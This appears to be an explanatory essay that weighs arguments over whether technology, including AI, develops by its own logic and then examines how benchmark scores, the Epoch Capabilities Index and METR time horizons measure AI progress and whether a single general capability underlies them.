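Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that his teachers had dismissed the view as a straw man, though some earlier writers had come close to holding it. Lewis Mumford wrote about "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul about "la technique", as though they were in charge and people merely served them. Later scholars studied in detail how people had developed technologies such as the bicycle, and found competing ideas and many dead ends. They concluded that nothing had fixed the result in advance.

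Dafoe separates several ideas that critics tend to lump together. People can pursue political aims through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Large systems gain momentum, so a city that has spread out around the car is hard to rebuild for pedestrians. Inventions have effects nobody intended. Finally, some trends last so long, in so many places, that individual decisions seem too small to explain them.

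Only the long trends give much support to the autonomous reading. The planners in Paris used technology to get what they wanted. Momentum makes early choices more important, since later generations have to live with them. If inventors often fail to foresee the effects of their work, that is evidence of their ignorance, but history could still have many possible courses.

Dafoe thinks scholars disagree partly because they work at different scales. Those who study a few engineers over a few years see decisions and accidents, while those who compare civilisations over centuries see regularities. He imagines scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern but can't explain how the moon moves the water. Similarly, someone who has found a long-term trend in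 technology can't say what would happen if a government interfered until they know the mechanism behind the trend.

Dafoe's proposed mechanism is military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival uses it to become richer or stronger, the group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the rival. This can work even when wars and bankruptcies are rare, because people foresee them and adapt. Such early adaptation also makes the mechanism hard to observe. Dafoe concedes that when a government modernises its army in peacetime, a historian could attribute the decision to an ideology of military greatness just as well as to fear of rivals.

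He therefore looked for a country that had resisted the pressure, and chose Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan then did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, the Japanese set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

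The Japanese government's choice lasted two centuries, probably helped by the sea around the country, and ended because Americans arrived with better weapons. Dafoe says few cases are this clear-cut, so Japan is evidence that competition can override a society's choice, but not of how often it does. He also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. If competition determines which technologies societies adopt, rivals who found a way to compete less, such as an agreement each side could verify, would also be under less pressure to adopt each other's technologies.

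### Is the order of inventions fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and argue that barriers can only delay it.

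People who argue that technology is an autonomous force take much of their evidence from inventions made independently at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that manufacturers now use to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

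These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had his process in 1886, from Héroult. They are weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult drew on the same published chemistry and worked in similar economies. If nobody had paid for the earlier research, both might have failed. The cases also can't show how many inventions were possible but never made, since those leave no record.

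The same limit applies to the claim that if Anthropic had closed in 2024, another firm would have taken its place. OpenAI or Google DeepMind might well have trained a similar model within months, because they had similar chips and had read the same papers. It doesn't follow that the model would have arrived just as soon if every company had spent half as much on chips.

In an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe made a more general version of this point to 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computing power was cheap enough to make them useful. He thinks that if they had missed those ideas, someone would probably have found them soon after computing power became cheap,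 because any PhD student could then have run the experiments. This is a plausible explanation of why breakthroughs come when they do, but it depends on the price of computing power, which fell because companies paid for better chips and factories.

Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire in 1519, when the Spanish arrived, because the two societies had shared no science. They had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities with rectangular street grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. This is better evidence than the telephone, but Barnett and colleagues picked out the similarities. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used carts, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians think this was because they had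 no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows.

The Spanish also had ships that could cross an ocean. The Aztecs might eventually have built such ships, but in 1521 they lost their empire to people who already had them. The few centuries' difference that a phrase like "roughly the same" leaves out mattered more to the Aztecs than everything the two civilisations had in common.

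### Technologies that people steered, delayed or gave up

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have held back some technologies. They say the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because coal, gas and other sources did the same job. They think human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so they aren't surprised that nobody has developed it in one generation. But they think that if a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, people can delay or regulate it but can't forgo it. Their examples include nuclear weapons, industrial machinery whose designs smugglers took out of Britain despite an export ban, and encryption software, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s before giving up within five years.

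As Drago points out, this claim is narrower than the one about the whole order of inventions. It is also easier to believe, because Dafoe's mechanism explains it. Rivals have to adopt a technology that gives someone a large advantage over them, but they have no such reason to copy a better type of concrete.

Several of Drago's cases therefore count only against the broader claim. The Romans made an exceptionally durable concrete that later builders couldn't reproduce for nearly two thousand years, so useful knowledge can disappear. The American government paid for the moon landings long before anyone could have made money from them, so a state can change the order in which technologies arrive. In neither case did people try to forgo a technology that was giving their rivals a decisive advantage.

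Renewable energy is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments subsidised solar and wind power anyway, and solar equipment became cheaper as manufacturers made more of it, until renewable power could compete. Barnett and colleagues could reply that fossil fuels were always replaceable, like nuclear power, but fossil fuels became replaceable at a competitive price only after people had paid to develop the alternative. Whether a technology has substitutes therefore depends partly on earlier choices and isn't a fixed fact about the technology.

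Similarly, Drago hopes that AI tools that help workers will become good enough to compete with systems that replace them. Nobody yet knows whether they will, and both sides have a business interest in the answer. Drago co-founded a company that builds such tools, and the Mechanize founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to work for them.

Even nuclear weapons, probably the best example of technology as an autonomous force, fit the claim only in part. Nine countries have built arsenals despite international efforts to stop them. But the world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Once physicists understood fission, it may have been very hard to ensure that nobody built a bomb, but the number of cities destroyed still depended on what governments and officers did. Similarly, someone could be right that a dangerous AI model was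 inevitable but wrong about the harm it would do.

China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreign producers would have profited enormously from it, and Japan kept its restrictions on guns for about 200 years. Barnett and colleagues can say that both technologies spread in the end. Drago complains that this makes their position unfalsifiable, because they can call any late technology inevitable and say that any that never appears was not decisive. They could answer him by naming some technologies that offer a quick advantage and predicting a date by which someone will have built each one. Without dates, no delay can refute their claim, but it is also of little use to a government planning for the next twenty years.

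Other critics object that past failures to control technology are a poor guide if people are getting better at cooperating. People may be getting better at it, but steering technology is difficult even for those who agree on where it should go. Dafoe points out that they need to find two workable paths and then predict the consequences of each. Finding even one is hard, since anyone who knew the next workable step could build a great business on it. This is a reason to expect many attempts at steering to fail, even if technology has no natural direction.

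### Robust outcomes and agents

If Barnett and colleagues are right that someone will eventually automate all work, this would happen under a wide range of choices by particular people. The causes would be what physics allows, what customers and armies are willing to pay for, and competition to supply them. Progress would not be a cause. Similarly, gravity and the slope of the land bring a stream to the valley floor, and "the descent" is only a name for what the water does.

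People aren't excused for what they do just because someone else would have done it in their place. If one of two burglars breaks a window, he broke it, even if the other would have done so a minute later. Likewise, a company that builds a harmful system can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have built it anyway. Drago calls the contrary view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved and who will be damned.

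An outcome can also be robust in some respects and not in others. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can affect timing, and they founded a company to bring full automation forward. But AI progress is a change over time, so if people control the timing, they control a large part of progress. Someone who believes full automation is inevitable can still think that companies will decide whether the ECI rises by 14 points a year or by 7, and Amodei's call for a slower pace depends only on companies having that choice.

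The answer also depends on the size of the change we imagine. The history of simultaneous invention suggests that progress at the frontier would hardly slow if one AI company closed. But that history is almost no evidence about what would happen if governments made AI companies pay for all the damage their models did, since every company would then have to reconsider what to build.

Dafoe gives competition a large role in history, but he also thinks that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments. He told 80,000 Hours that this is why he joined DeepMind to advise its leaders.

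## One capability or many: the statistics of benchmark scores

If one underlying ability drove all of a model's skills, developers could raise an index such as the ECI only by improving that ability, and every skill would improve as a result. Researchers have looked for such an ability in tables of benchmark scores, using methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, was responsible. AI models' scores follow the same pattern, and researchers disagree about why, much as they do about people's scores.

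### Finding a general factor

Suppose four AI models take four tests.

| Model | Coding | Office tasks | Physics | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 24 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| B | 32 | 38 | 42 | 48 | 40 |
| C | 58 | 52 | 68 | 62 | 60 |
| D | 84 | 86 | 74 | 76 | 80 |

The models finish in the same order on every test, so any two columns of scores are strongly correlated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between models. Here that sum weights every test equally, so it ranks the models by their average scores, and it accounts for 94% of the variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, adds the coding and office scores and subtracts the physics and mathematics scores. It accounts for another 5%. Models A and D score high on it because they are better at practical tasks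 relative to their averages, while B and C are better at science relative to theirs.

Factor analysis starts with an assumption about how the scores arise. With a single factor it is

zⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here zⱼ is a model's standardised score on test j, and f is its level of the factor, which is the same for every test. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the factor affects the test. The error eⱼ covers everything peculiar to that test, such as confusing instructions or mistakes in the answer key. If only the factor links the tests, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that PCA in effect leaves out the error term, so the quirks of a single test can end up in the components.

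A researcher can keep extracting smaller and smaller factors, so she needs a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, she fills tables of the same size with random numbers and keeps only the factors larger than those from the random tables.

### The same pattern in different datasets

Burnell and colleagues (2023) did an early factor analysis of scores from 29 language models. According to Kearns, they extracted three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but their sample was too small for the factor model to fit well. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a language model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

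Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data, with 591 models and twelve tests, and found an average correlation of 0.73. They tried to group the tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a statistical model with those groups to fit. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they concluded that the scores are better evidence of achievement, meaning what the models have learned, than of intelligence.

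Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Many models had taken only some of the tests, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the benchmarks look more correlated than they are. In Krakauer's much smaller table of 19 models and five benchmarks, with no scores missing, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

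These percentages depend on which models and tests a researcher includes. A table with both very weak and very strong models will have a large general factor, because the weak ones fail at nearly everything. The number of factors also depends on the stopping rule. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in a table of 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than parallel analysis.

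### Adjusting for size

A general factor might reflect only that some models are bigger or newer than others. In the table above, suppose developers released models A to D a year apart. The average score then rises by 20 points a year, and if we subtract this trend, the general factor disappears. The remaining coding scores are 6, −8, −2 and 4, and the remaining physics scores are −4, 2, 8 and −6. The two sets are negatively correlated, and no model is above the trend on both.

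Kearns made this kind of adjustment for size using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that ranges from logic to detecting sarcasm. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Size predicted scores on some tasks much better than on others, accounting for 52% of the variance in one and 12% in another. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains.

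Kearns's factor models seem to give a more dramatic result. In an ordinary model, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, which excludes variation specific to each task. In the model he prefers, size affects the factors, and the two largest account for 41% and 36%. He concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size.

But Kearns had also changed the scale of the scores, so that gains near the top counted for more. If we ignore lucky guesses, a rise from 95% to 99% is about as large on his new scale as a rise from 50% to 84%. When he rescaled the scores but left size out of the model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37% of the common variance, almost exactly the same as before. So the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, had broken up the dominant factor.

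### Zhu's test of recent models

Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, adjusted for release date instead. The scores came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu tested all the hypotheses on the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

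Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval, for example, ranks models by comparing pairs of their answers to professional tasks, and another gives them banking tasks. To test whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that academic tests don't, Zhu set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds in advance. Zhu's own file records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the data, although public registration would have been better evidence.

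The first hypothesis was that a single factor would account for more than half of the common variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which by definition accounts for all the common variance, so Zhu calculated its share after extracting three factors. The share was 74.5%, which supported the hypothesis.

The next hypothesis had two parts. Zhu expected release date to account for at least 30% of the variation in the models' levels of this factor, and it accounted for about half (R² = 0.505). Zhu also expected that adjusting for date would lower the factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, so this part failed.

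Missing the threshold by a tenth of a point means little, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. It's unclear from the 96 configurations whether the adjustment lowers the share at all. With only one configuration of each model, 89 in total, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results.

The part of the factor that goes with release date also reflects real improvement. Newer models are better at both physics and coding, and adjusting for date removes this improvement along with any coincidence in timing. The adjusted scores show only whether models that are unusually good at one thing for their date are also unusually good at others. They mostly are, unlike the four models in the invented table.

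Zhu's third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after adjusting for date. It failed, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one. But a test of broad knowledge loaded at 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks did, so "economic" is a poor name for the factor.

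The last hypothesis was that three factors would predict scores on economic benchmarks better than an average would. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, summarized either by their average or by three factors. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, the average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the hypothesis passed. They also gave better predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks.

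This advantage depends on the prediction method. With two methods based on decision trees, which can fit more complicated relationships, the average did better than the factors by a much larger margin. Zhu gives these results less weight because trees predicted the economic scores worse than ridge regression did, and 96 cases are few for such flexible methods. That is reasonable, but the plan didn't specify which method would count.

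Zhu's results are good evidence that an average summarises most of the differences between current models. There is weaker evidence that it leaves out some differences, and these don't match the division between academic tests and paid work. An analyst predicting how well a model will do office work is therefore better off with several scores, but loses little by using only the index.

### Has the general factor weakened?

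Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed as companies have changed how they build models. When he adjusted for the release dates of his 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive. He also compared models released at about the same time, for which date matters little. The share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks all companies at first made similar models bigger, then began to specialise.

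Seven models are very few for such a comparison. Krakauer also reports 64% for models released since September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models on four benchmarks. This was too little data for him to run parallel analysis. Where he could run it, he never found a second factor larger than chance would produce.

Saturation could also explain the fall. Once all the strong models score about 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences come largely from luck and faulty questions. Correlations with other benchmarks then drop, even if one ability still drives the scores.

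Most of the correlations between benchmarks become negative when Krakauer removes the first component, which Krakauer interprets as evidence of trade-offs between skills. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. When the tests have roughly equal weight, removing the first component is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders then add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, the remainders should have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Which pairs stay positive could still be informative, but even that pattern was unstable. After the first component was removed, the correlation between competition mathematics and hard science questions fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

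### Scores with more than one dimension

In Epoch's analysis, the second component was about as large as chance could produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools, but relatively bad at vision and mathematics. Epoch named the component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

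An index could report more than one number for each model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used a formula that shows how this might work. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and b is the difficulty of the question. The model's general ability is θ₀, and θₖ is an ability that matters only for benchmark k. The weights a₀ and aₖ determine how much the question depends on each ability. Without θₖ, the formula describes a single ability, much as the ECI does.

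Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures of ability, using the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. They preferred the structure with a general ability and a special ability for each benchmark, partly because it is easy to interpret. A structure with six unrelated abilities fitted the correlations worse but predicted held-out answers almost as well. The more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names are an incomplete guide to the abilities behind the answers.

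The general ability rose strongly with model size, by 1.05 on its scale for each tenfold increase in parameters, and this estimate was stable. Most of the special abilities hardly changed with size, but the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose by 0.52.

Training after the main training run had a different pattern. Models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 higher on the special ability for following instructions. They were 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, though that estimate was much less reliable, and slightly lower on general ability. Different people built the models being compared, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. But if tuning has these effects, it raises some skills while lowering others, like the diets that change two kinds of cholesterol in different proportions.

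The choice between one number and several matters most at the top of the ranking, where people measure progress at the frontier. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by general ability, after adjusting for who had built and tuned them. The overall order was similar, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Using several scores per model can also improve forecasts. In work that Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components. They used these to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks, and the predictions were more accurate than those based on training compute. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the other two added detail to what was mostly a single ranking. Kearns tried factors instead of components and got smaller errors on average, but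 the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a general factor doesn't prove a common cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36. If all the abilities matter equally, the correlation between the tests is 36/60, or 0.6. If each test draws on 80 of the 100, the correlation is 0.8, close to the average correlation of 0.79 between Zhu's benchmarks.

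Tests of AI models overlap similarly. A physics problem and an office task both require a model to read English, follow formatting instructions, do some arithmetic and keep track of earlier steps. On Thomson's account, a model with a high general factor simply has more of these small abilities. A developer who improves the model's arithmetic will raise its scores on the many tests that require arithmetic, but not on the rest.

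Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A simplified version with two abilities is

x₁ = r₁ + mx₂

x₂ = r₂ + mx₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are what each ability would be without help from the other, and m is the strength of the help. If r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two abilities is 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.8 when m is 0.5.

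Van der Maas and colleagues described how children develop, but something similar might happen across generations of AI models. A model that codes well can help its developers produce mathematics problems for training the next model, and practicing on them might make that model better at coding.

A common cause with a loading of about 0.89 on both tests would also produce a correlation of 0.8. So we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, but we might be able to tell from an intervention. Under mutualism, if developers raise r₁ by 1, the first ability eventually rises by 1.33 and the second by 0.67. If a common cause is the only link between the tests, practice that improves the score on just one of them doesn't improve the score on the other.

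Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2003) drew a related distinction between a quantity that causes its measurements and one that consists of them. A fever causes the readings on three thermometers, and heating one of the thermometers doesn't give the patient a fever. Socioeconomic status consists of income, education, occupation and the like. A pay rise improves someone's status, but the higher status doesn't then give them a degree. Hardy and colleagues draw pairs of diagrams for benchmark scores that differ in this way. In one diagram the arrows run from ability to scores, and in the other they run from scores to a total.

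The ECI doesn't cause the benchmark scores it is calculated from, but it might estimate something that does, as a thermometer reading estimates a fever. A good fit to a single factor doesn't show whether such a cause exists, because strongly correlated scores would fit well even without one.

Borsboom and colleagues also warned against interpreting a factor that describes differences between people as a mechanism inside each person. The factors in this section describe differences between models, and they could be entirely accurate even if no single component inside any model functioned as a general ability.

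### Deep or contingent?

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They improve all of them anyway because customers want models that can do many things.

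In the contingent world, the scores also have a common cause, but it is outside the models. Money, chips and managers' decisions raise all the scores together. If a company stopped paying for work on mathematics, its models would stop improving at mathematics but keep improving at coding. The general factor would then be a summary of a spending pattern, and it would be a mistake to expect the scores to keep rising together after the spending changed.

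AI history offers examples of both. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if any training improved everything. But Epoch notes that skills learned this way might still transfer to other work.

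Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But nobody outside the AI companies knows what the models have seen, so it is hard to tell which tasks are unusual. The selection of popular tests is also biased, since people pay most attention to those that the best models fail.

A more direct test would train copies of the same model on different subjects. One copy could get extra training in coding, another in biology, and a third in a mixture of everything. In the deep world, the coding copy would improve at biology roughly as much as its general ability rose. In the contingent world, it would improve only at coding. Mutualism and Thomson's account both predict something in between, and Thomson's also predicts larger gains on tests that share more small abilities with coding. The experimenters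 would have to give each copy the same extra computing power and use test questions that no copy had seen.

Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such links from existing scores using causal representation learning. They used more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and controlled for each model's base model, so that differences between base models wouldn't look like links between abilities. They inferred three factors in a chain, with general problem-solving affecting instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

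The result depends on strong assumptions. Each score must be a weighted sum of the factors, with the same weights for every family of models, and nothing unmeasured can affect two factors at once. The last assumption is doubtful, because someone who tunes a model to follow instructions may well include mathematics problems in the same training data. Instruction following and mathematical skill would then improve together even if neither helped the other.

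The best available evidence suggests a mixture of the two worlds that depends on what developers do. Larger models tend to be better at most things, as one would expect in the deep world, while instruction tuning is associated with better scores on some tests and worse scores on others. If that is right, "a rise of 5 points on the ECI" describes the effect of making a model bigger fairly completely, but is a much poorer description of the effect of buying practice tasks in one industry.

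If investment fell in the deep world, cheaper ways to train a general ability would still improve models broadly. In the contingent world, Epoch expects broad improvement to continue only while developers can afford to work on every skill separately.

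## How the choice of scale shapes the trend

Even if a single number describes a model's ability well, someone has to decide how much improvement counts as one unit. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved along a fairly straight line since September 2024. On METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes of human work, improvement over the same period looks like a steep upward curve. Most of the difference comes from the units. So anyone who says progress is steady or explosive, or that an extra unit raises revenue by some amount, needs to know what the units mean.

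### From benchmark scores to the ECI

Epoch calculates the ECI with a formula from item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who have taken different exams:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the fraction of benchmark b that model m gets right. C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%.

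To get from a score s to a capability, we reverse the formula:

C_m − D_b = ln(s/(1 − s)) / α_b

The quantity s/(1 − s) is the odds of a right answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If one model scores 40% and another scores 60%, the logarithms of their odds are −0.405 and 0.405, a difference of 0.81. The second model is therefore 0.81/0.08, or about 10, ECI points ahead on WeirdML, but only 0.81/0.21, or about 3.9, points ahead on ARC-AGI. A rise from 80% to 95% on ARC-AGI takes 7.4 points, although it is a smaller rise in score than from 40% to 60%.

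Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the models' overlapping results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. The calculation uses no release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

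The scores can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same. If we double them all and halve the slopes, the formula still predicts the same scores. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and set its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 was at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, while Epoch now puts them at 150 and 130. GPT-5 was 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old scale and is 15% above it on the new one, but neither percentage measures how much better it is.

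### Why the scores say more about order than about gaps

Comparisons between gaps stay the same when we change the scale's zero and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But they depend on using a logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 80% and 95% on one benchmark. The table shows the size of the two yearly gains under three curves, each in its own units.

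| Curve | 50% to 80% | 80% to 95% | Apparent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1.56 | 12% faster |
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.80 | 5% slower |
| Gompertz | 1.13 | 1.47 | 30% faster |

The normal curve looks almost the same as the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve is lopsided and levels off slowly near the top. All three put the models in the same order, but whether progress appears to have sped up depends on which curve is used.

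More benchmarks help us choose between curves only if all benchmarks share the same curve shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, we can stretch the capability scale however we like and bend the curves to keep the predicted scores the same. The scores then determine only the order of the models, and even for that we have to assume that one dimension of ability is enough.

In practice, the ECI's line would look similar with any of the usual curves. If we number Epoch's 13 record-holding models from 1 to 13, those numbers have a correlation of 0.99 with the models' ECI scores, so the line is nearly straight even when we ignore the size of the gaps between models. Counting records would be a poor measure of progress, because a company could double its apparent pace by releasing each improvement in two halves. The ECI doesn't have that fault, but the straightness of its line is weak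 evidence that it measures the gaps correctly.

Even with a perfect curve, we wouldn't know what the gaps between scores mean. A locksmith who opens 95% of the locks in a test has about twice the odds of success of one who opens 90%. She is probably the better locksmith, but we can't conclude that she is twice as good. Similarly, the ECI measures how likely models are to answer benchmark questions correctly, and their other abilities need not improve at the same rate.

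### How METR fits a time horizon

METR wanted to compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that no single benchmark had both easy enough and hard enough tasks, so METR combined three. The easiest has 66 single-step software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

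For each model, METR then fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes skilled humans, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch's formula with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the AI models' scores, while METR gets it by timing people.

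If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, it should complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 12 minutes.

Because the horizon enters the formula as a logarithm, a steady rise in capability becomes exponential growth in minutes. Ho and colleagues found that, on their original scale, this equation describes the relationship:

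horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The equation converts GPT-4's capability of 1.60 to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. A difference of 1.05 units on the capability index thus corresponds to a 48-fold difference in horizon. The equation accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for a similar equation based on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. The index is useful for predicting horizons, though some of the agreement may come from using the same kind of curve for both.

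Recent progress looks much larger in minutes than in doublings. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the gain is log₂(719/293), or about 1.3. Opus 4.6 also scores 5 points higher on the ECI, which is roughly one doubling at the rate Epoch reported when it launched the index.

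The date when AI got halfway to Opus 4.6's time horizon also depends on the scale. In minutes, AI was still less than halfway when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. If we count doublings from GPT-2's two seconds, GPT-4 was about halfway in 2023, since Lee gives its horizon as 4 minutes. These comparisons ignore the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so it could be ahead of Opus 4.5 by almost nothing or by nearly four doublings.

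Counting in doublings is probably closer to what people mean by ability than counting in minutes. The time people need tends to rise steeply with difficulty, so an expert may do in an hour what takes a trainee a week, and few of us would call the expert 40 times as able. If each extra level of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, a model that gains one level a year will double its horizon every year. The exponential growth would then depend as much on how human time rises with difficulty as on how AI improves. But a customer who pays programmers by the hour might reasonably count in minutes, because a model that completes two-day jobs may save her twice as much per job as one that completes one-day jobs.

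Horizons also depend on whom METR times. If the programmers had all been half as fast, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. If slower programmers lost proportionally more time on long tasks, the doubling time would be shorter. For example, if every task time t became t^1.2, the doubling time would be five sixths as long.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

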